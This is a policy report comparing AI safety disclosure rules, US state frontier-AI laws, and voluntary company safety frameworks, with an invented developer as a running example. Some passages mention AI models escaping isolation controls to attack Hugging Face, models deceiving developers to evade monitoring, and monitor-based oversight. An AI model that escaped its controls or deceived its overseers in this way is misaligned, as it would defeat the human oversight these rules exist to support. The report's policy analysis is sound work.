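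In rare cases, even the reason for a redaction could be dangerous, for instance if it revealed a previously unknown way to make a weapon. The company could then disclose only that it had withheld a result and which authority had received it.

### Who reads what, and when

Redaction is easier when different readers get different versions. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer, who needs the full details of any weakness to fix it. The table shows one way to apply this idea to Larkspur's biology test, though no current law requires the whole arrangement.

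| Reader | What Larkspur shares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | All test records, including abandoned runs, and access to the staff who ran them | During testing |
| Regulator | The full report, the tasks and the transcripts | Before wide internal use, and again before release |
| Vetted researchers | A sample of tasks and transcripts, under a confidentiality agreement | Within weeks of release |
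| Public | Scores, intervals, the threshold, the decision and the reason for each redaction | On the day of release |

The timing of disclosure affects what each reader can do. An auditor who arrives after testing has to trust the company's list of the tests it ran. A regulator who reads the report before release can object while the company can still change its plans. Public disclosure on release day comes too late to change those plans, but it helps customers choose safeguards and lets outside experts find mistakes before the company tests its next model. Vetted researchers can check whether the grading was fair, which requires more information than a score.

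Tiered access also has drawbacks. Each additional reader of a dangerous file could leak it, and someone has to decide who is trustworthy. If the company decides, it may leave out its critics, so a regulator or a public research body would be a better judge.

### A report written for regulators

Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 guide to reporting on internal use is the most detailed model for a confidential report. They designed it to satisfy California and New York law and the EU's Code of Practice. They wrote it because these rules, especially the two state laws, let developers decide most of what goes into such a report.

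The company first asks whether an internal model is riskier than anything it has released, because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If so, the company checks whether its last safety case still holds. It has 14 days to send the regulator an update if the model's abilities, behaviour or access to company systems have become riskier, or if a serious incident has undermined the safety case. Otherwise, it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

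Besides benchmark scores, the guide suggests reporting how much of the model's code enters company systems without human review, and whether the model can increase its own access. If another AI model monitors it, the company reports what share of known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. The company also describes what the model did when it was given a chance to misbehave and seemed to be unwatched. The confidential annex on insiders includes the number of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

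The guide's rules for the argument would improve almost any report. The company must present the strongest case against its own conclusion and state how uncertain it is. It must also explain why it left out any kind of evidence, so a regulator can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, which stated that the model's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. A technical annex contains the prompts, software and scoring rules so an auditor can repeat the tests.

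The guide has two weaknesses. A company only has to argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI, so the standard weakens if public models become more dangerous. The 14-day timetable would also let staff use a riskier model for two weeks before the regulator read the argument for it. The guide's authors warn that reports cannot replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators have the capacity to assess them.

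## What must developers publish under US state law?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest frontier developers publish a safety framework and, whenever they release a frontier model, a report on its risks. None of the three requires a public assessment before training. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the wording is identical because New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace all three.

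### Who has to comply

The enacted text of California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

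Whether a company must report on a model depends on the size of both the company and the model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so SB 53 required no report on them, however capable they were. Lawmakers had considered wider coverage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill passed, lists excluding models below the compute threshold as one of the changes made to answer opponents.

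The assessments concern catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

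The second of these leaves a gap because a criminal who closely directs a model during a cyberattack is providing human oversight. The attack may therefore fall outside the definition even if it does billions of dollars of damage. Larkspur's threat model included someone using a stolen copy of its model in this way. A company could assess that danger voluntarily, but the state laws might not require it to report the result.

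### What California makes public

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies, its protection of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

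Suppose Larkspur earns enough to count as a large developer, and raises its cyberattack threshold from 50 to 60 percent on day 46 of its run, just after the model scores 45 percent. It could wait 30 days, until day 76, to publish the change. By then the model would have spent a week in reinforcement learning, the stage that the lower threshold was meant to prepare the company for.

The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this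 in a system card.

Developers may redact what they need to to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the full text for five years, but the act does not require them to send it to the state.

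SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban may be the best protection against a one-line report like Larkspur's: "The model scored below our threshold for biological risk." The line was true, but the test was too small to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The state's attorney general could argue that the line misled readers. Larkspur would reply that it had reported its score honestly, and a court would have to decide whether leaving out the uncertainty was reasonable.

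### What only the state sees

Letting employees use a model does not count as deployment, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model it never releases. This exempts the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

When large developers assess the risks of using their own models internally, they send summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the Assembly committee. The schedule is slow compared with the pace of releases. If staff start using a model the day after the company sends a summary,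 the state may not learn about it for three months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

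The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only under the fourth heading, and it might not qualify even there. The models got past the controls that isolated them, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. OpenAI was also testing their hacking ability at the time, though it had not asked them to attack an outside company. A law meant to warn the state about dangerous models should make clear whether such an attack qualifies. According to the committee, lawmakers had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, again to meet objections.

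Employees can also give the state information. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Contractors are not protected because lawmakers removed them from the bill.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. The earlier maximum was $10 million.

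### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally less like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, according to her approval memorandum, cited in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says this version closely tracks California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the original covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The final version uses California's test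 instead.

New York's amended text, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's law in several places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation. However, New York's act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

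New York's law may differ most from California's in the power it gives regulators to make rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the law and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It might, for example, require companies to state how many tasks a test contained and how uncertain the score was. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards to accept in place of the state's own. New York could therefore raise its standards without passing another law, though it is not yet clear how much the office will require.

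### The audit that two states dropped

California has twice come close to requiring independent audits. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them. SB 53 originally required them from 2030, but lawmakers removed that clause before passing the bill. New York's lawmakers also dropped an audit clause that was in an early version of the RAISE Act.

Both states kept a much weaker requirement. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and each transparency report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risks. On that reading, a company could comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators.

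Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. He argued that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. Neither the California nor the New York law has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

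The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It can see any material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to work on company premises and forbid it from taking notes or making copies.

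The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, which the state also receives. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

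Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is an improvement because an auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But the audit measures compliance with the law's section on frameworks and reports, and the company writes its own framework. Larkspur's auditor could find that nobody ran the test scheduled for day 69, but would have no duty to ask whether 50 percent was a sensible threshold. The law also does not require the auditor to test a model. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section.

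### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Public | Framework and transparency report | Detailed framework, transparency report, list of large developers | Framework, transparency report with machine-readable summaries, redacted audit report, list of large developers |
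| State only | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries, incident reports, contact details | Internal-use summaries, incident reports, contact details |
| Due before a large developer trains a new model | Nothing specific to the model | Current statement of ownership and contacts | Current statement of ownership and contacts |
| Due by deployment | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
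| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

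The ownership statement is the closest any of these laws comes to a pre-training duty. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop" a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and can be fined $1,000 for each day it fails to file one. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes nothing about the model, its compute or its risks. It also would not give advance notice of a new developer's first training run, because the laws do not cover that run until it has begun.

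When an established developer starts a new training run, its framework will usually already be public. Readers can learn from it which abilities the company considers dangerous, but not how close the company expects the next model to come to them. An earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-A*, also focused on release. Its duties applied "before deploying" a model, even though the section's heading referred to training.

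### What developers decide for themselves

In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. No law in the three states names a test that developers must run. Larkspur could examine biological risk with 60 laboratory tasks, with six, or with a panel of experts who never use the model, if its framework allowed it.

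Companies also choose their own thresholds. Each law requires them to disclose the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but doesn't set a level or require companies to explain why the level they chose is safe. Two companies could get the same result on the same test, and one could report that its model is dangerous while the other reports that its model is acceptable.

The developer also chooses how much detail to give. None of the laws defines "summary" or requires developers to report the number of tasks, a confidence interval, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or any abandoned runs. California and Illinois encourage but do not require reports that match or exceed industry best practice. New York requires detail in the framework, but not in the results for a particular model.

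There is a good argument for some of this freedom. Tests go out of date quickly, and those written into law in 2025 might by now measure abilities that every frontier model has. The companies also know more than legislators about how to test their models. But a reporting standard would last longer than a list of tests. A company can disclose its sample size and uncertainty for any test, so lawmakers could have required this without deciding how to measure biological risk.

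The penalties give developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises specific tests by specific dates takes on more legal risk than one that promises to test "as appropriate". Illinois's auditors may expose vague promises, but they can only hold a company to what it promised.

### California's first year

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* identifies continuing oversight as SB 53's main strength, because annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports should create a feedback loop that makes compliance ongoing. Brookings also argues that the law's standard for catastrophic risk amounts to a duty of care, which courts and regulators could apply to a company's conduct. The law's text only weakly supports this argument. "Due care" appears in the legislature's statement of intent, but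 the operative sections require companies to disclose information, follow their own frameworks and avoid misleading anyone, all of which a company could do and still release a dangerous model.

In a November 2026 study of how to implement the law, Singer and colleagues point out that some risks that were hypothetical when it passed are now documented. They treat several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. California's early answers also matter in New York and Illinois, which have adopted the same approach.

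Singer and colleagues call that approach "trust but verify", but so far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no specific power to demand test records, examine a model or send in an auditor. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since finishing their work on the study, one of them has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

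Critics have alleged breaches of SB 53, but there is no official evidence yet about its first year. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised totals. Because the law covers so few developers, officials may have to keep even those totals vague to avoid identifying a company.

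The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, with its first recommendations due by the same date. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it. Definitions that made this clearer to companies would make a pre-training duty easier to enforce, but the legislature would still have to create that duty.

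## How do legal duties differ from voluntary safety frameworks?

California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents. Anthropic wrote the first in 2023, and other companies followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act.

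A voluntary framework and a legal duty can require the same tests. The main difference is who can release the company from them. A company can rewrite its own framework whenever its board agrees, but only lawmakers, a regulator or a court can lift a legal duty. Many duties now in force combine the two, because they legally require a company to keep promises that it wrote and can still change.

### What each company promises

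Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version of the oldest framework. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires no assessment before training. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any model in internal use that the company considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. If staff start using such a model between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model is riskier.

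The public can therefore learn about the risks of unreleased models, which California's law lets companies report to the state in confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 60 pages to the danger that a model with wide access to important systems might sabotage them. It also describes a review before internal use and includes Claude's review of the argument.

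The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required it to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, or after six months of improvements in post-training. Version 3.4 sets no such interval for reassessment.

OpenAI comes closer to a check before training. It writes safety documents for reinforcement learning runs and reviews models before staff use and before release, but none of these steps comes before pretraining. It publishes its test results in system cards.

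OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the company's High and Critical levels and has a group of company leaders recommend safeguards. Top management can reject their advice, under the oversight of a board committee. In August, eWeek reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company runs "early warning" tests to check whether a model is close to one. If a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before release. It also reviews one before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. Under the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to run tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Neither version requires the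 company to finish an assessment before training. Google publishes results in model cards, with a longer report for some models.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) calls for the company to hold back a model that reaches "high" risk and stop developing one that reaches "critical" risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) sets unusually exact limits for release. For example, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions that xAI wants it to refuse. Both documents concentrate on existing models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh among the companies it graded.

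### What companies have promised together

The clearest joint promise about assessing risks before training is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether an early assessment is necessary.

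The signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They agreed to publish how they carried out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. The text contains no penalties and gives no one the power to decide whether a company has broken its commitments.

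In the United States, the June 2026 order on access for federal testers is voluntary too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after the summer's run of incidents. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

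1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer applies during training but does not require a forecast beforehand. The reports go to the board and need not be published. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the companies already had some of these practices. The model that attacked Hugging Face had got past one of them.

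The accord creates no legal duties, though its text says laws might eventually be sensible. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

The White House has since added deadlines, though a company that misses one faces no fine. The companies have agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards.

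### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the strongest promises any developer had made. GovAI explains that under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations.

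Anthropic's recommendations for AI that can automate AI research differ greatly from its own commitments. It recommends that developers of such AI have security of roughly level SL4 on RAND's scale, one level above that needed to stop criminal gangs. It also recommends controls that even the company's chief executive could not easily get around. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, better testing of its safeguards and public reports on the results.

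*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The company has therefore reached a point where it recommends safeguards it has not promised to have.

Anthropic changed its policy because it sees safety as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

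Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic must match their safeguards before it goes ahead. Neither promise applies in a close race if even one rival is careless. A pause might be most valuable then, but Anthropic thinks that pausing alone in that situation could do harm.

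No outsider had to approve the change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on the day it took effect. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, notes in his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer.

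Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it liked. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rules to avoid triggering them, but does not prove it. If the threshold had been set by law, Anthropic would have had to justify the change to someone who could refuse it.

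The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own threshold for intolerable risk and can consider rivals when it does so. That reply may be correct, but if it is, the commitments require little.

Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model on 30 November, and Amodei said that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to the model's release, whereas Faisal calls it a delay to pretraining. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced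 models. A company can evidently hold back when no rule requires it, but Anthropic chose the length of this delay and will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress.

### Voluntary and legal duties compared

The table compares a purely voluntary framework with three kinds of legal duty. The last column uses the EU's requirement to notify the Commission about large models as its example.

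| | Voluntary framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Duty fixed by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The company | The legislature sets the compute line; the company sets its capability thresholds | The Act sets the compute line; the company sets its risk tiers | Lawmakers |
| Who can change it? | The company | The company can change its own thresholds, but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days | The company can change its own tiers, but must send the AI Office the new text | Lawmakers, or the Commission within limits |
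| Whom does it bind? | Companies that volunteer | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The Act binds all developers of systemic-risk models on the EU market; the Code binds those that sign | Every developer of such a model |
| Who checks? | The company and reviewers it chooses | The attorney general can sue, but no one makes routine inspections | The AI Office | The AI Office |
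| What follows a breach? | Criticism and lost trust | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaking the Act | The same |

A voluntary framework can cover more models than a legal duty does. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its released models, including the many that fall below California's compute threshold, so the public learns more than it would if Anthropic did only what California requires.

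Interpreting a threshold confers almost as much power as setting it. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy makes judgement calls about what it means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule the company. A regulator or court could settle such a dispute if the law gave it a threshold to apply and access to the evidence.

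The company can also set the terms of an outside check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic's policy now requires independent review in some cases and bars reviewers only from revealing confidential information, but Anthropic could change those terms.

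A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. Companies generally may not mislead customers or investors, so a false statement about a safety practice could lead to a lawsuit even if no AI law required the practice. Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold carries more legal risk in a securities filing than it would in a blog post. These general laws punish deception, but they do not stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

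Governments can also withdraw legal duties, as President Trump did when he revoked the federal executive order that required reporting on training runs. A statute is more durable than an executive order because a legislature has to vote to repeal it.

### When the law enforces a company's own promises

The three state laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding. A company can write more than one document, so whether a promise is binding depends on which one contains it.

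Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not designed to meet every legal requirement, and that separate documents deal with laws such as SB 53. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May. In publishing it, OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further than the law. When OpenAI uses its models internally, the Frontier Governance Framework covers only the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

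A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary document might therefore not violate SB 53. The attorney general could argue that the promise was part of the company's framework in practice, or that the company's statements were misleading, but no court appears to have decided the question. A legislature that wanted to avoid the dispute could define the framework to include every public commitment on catastrophic risk. Companies might respond by making fewer commitments.

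Companies can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act's duties still apply if they leave the Code. Anthropic ended its promise to pause by changing its own policy, but no company can end its duties under the Act that way. Even so, a signatory sets its own risk tiers and can argue for less demanding ones.

Larkspur, the invented company, says in its framework that it will stop training if its model completes 50 percent of the simulated cyberattacks before stronger protections are ready. On day 69 the model scores 52 percent, and the protections need five more days. If Larkspur rents its 100,000 chips for $2 an hour each, waiting would cost $4.8 million a day, or $24 million in total.

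If the framework is purely voluntary, the board can raise the threshold to 60 percent that afternoon and continue training. Employees may object, and some may resign or talk to journalists.

In California, Larkspur could do the same, as long as it published the change in time. If it ignored the framework without changing it, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million, which is what the chips cost for five hours. The fine alone would not make a cautious decision cheaper than a reckless one, although the lawsuit could damage the company's reputation.

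The possible fine is much larger in the EU, but the Commission would have to show that Larkspur had violated the Act. A broken promise in the framework would be useful evidence. Larkspur could still change the 50 percent threshold, because neither the EU nor any of the three states has a law that fixes it.

### Speed and competition

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can change as quickly as the technology. For example, part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve. In April the company clarified that it meant twice as much progress in AI capabilities. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the doubled rate would fit two normal years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase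 (9 × 9). A legislature that had enacted the February wording would have needed to amend the law within weeks.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, deciding that a steady overall pace of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gave no strong reason to expect that. This reasoning is defensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach, only months before the company announced that it had reached it. A company that can revise its own framework can correct mistakes, but it can also avoid an inconvenient result. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its changes, so outsiders can at least judge each one.

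Companies also know things that regulators do not, and they can try unproven procedures. Anthropic calls the outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment, because no established organisations or methods existed for it. If such an experiment goes well, lawmakers can copy it, as they copied the frameworks themselves.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition can spread good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The evidence is one executive's experience of hiring, and Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also produces a race to the bottom. The strategy also works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

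Competition is also the main argument against relying on voluntary rules, and Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy support that argument. Suppose two companies would each pause if the other did, but neither will pause alone. A promise from one achieves little unless the other believes it and makes the same promise. A law could give both the assurance they need, with little burden on either. If one company would prefer to continue while its rival paused, the law would also need penalties large enough to change that company's decision.

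Voluntary agreements also do not bind companies that choose not to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did not join the sixteen companies in Seoul, and the six signatories of the White House accord include no Chinese or European developer. A law can bind some of these companies. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that sells its model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. But neither European nor American law can easily control a company that trains a model in China for use there.

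The companies with the best-known voluntary frameworks now ask for legislation. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's proposals for a law include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities, and supports some state bills until Congress acts. It also plans to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support. Both companies may hope for rules that suit them, but their support for legislation weakens the claim that voluntary frameworks are enough.

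## How well have developers kept their commitments?

Most leading developers have published the safety documents they promised, but the documents commit them to little. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has followed its own, so researchers have mostly graded the documents themselves.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French research group SaferAI. The researchers scored the frameworks that twelve companies had promised to write under the Seoul commitments. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them, and decide who in the company is responsible. These four areas count equally towards the final score, but within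 each one the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 25 percent if it gave a few details, and up to 100 percent if its coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. The study includes the reason for each score, so readers can dispute individual scores.

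Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18. Anthropic's total is the average of its scores for identifying risks (26 percent), analysing them (21), reducing them (41) and governance (49). No company reached 50 percent in any area.

Nearly all twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and none scored above 10 percent. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and readers who don't know that level can't judge whether the promised safeguards are strong enough.

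The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration. They therefore also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could thus improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent.

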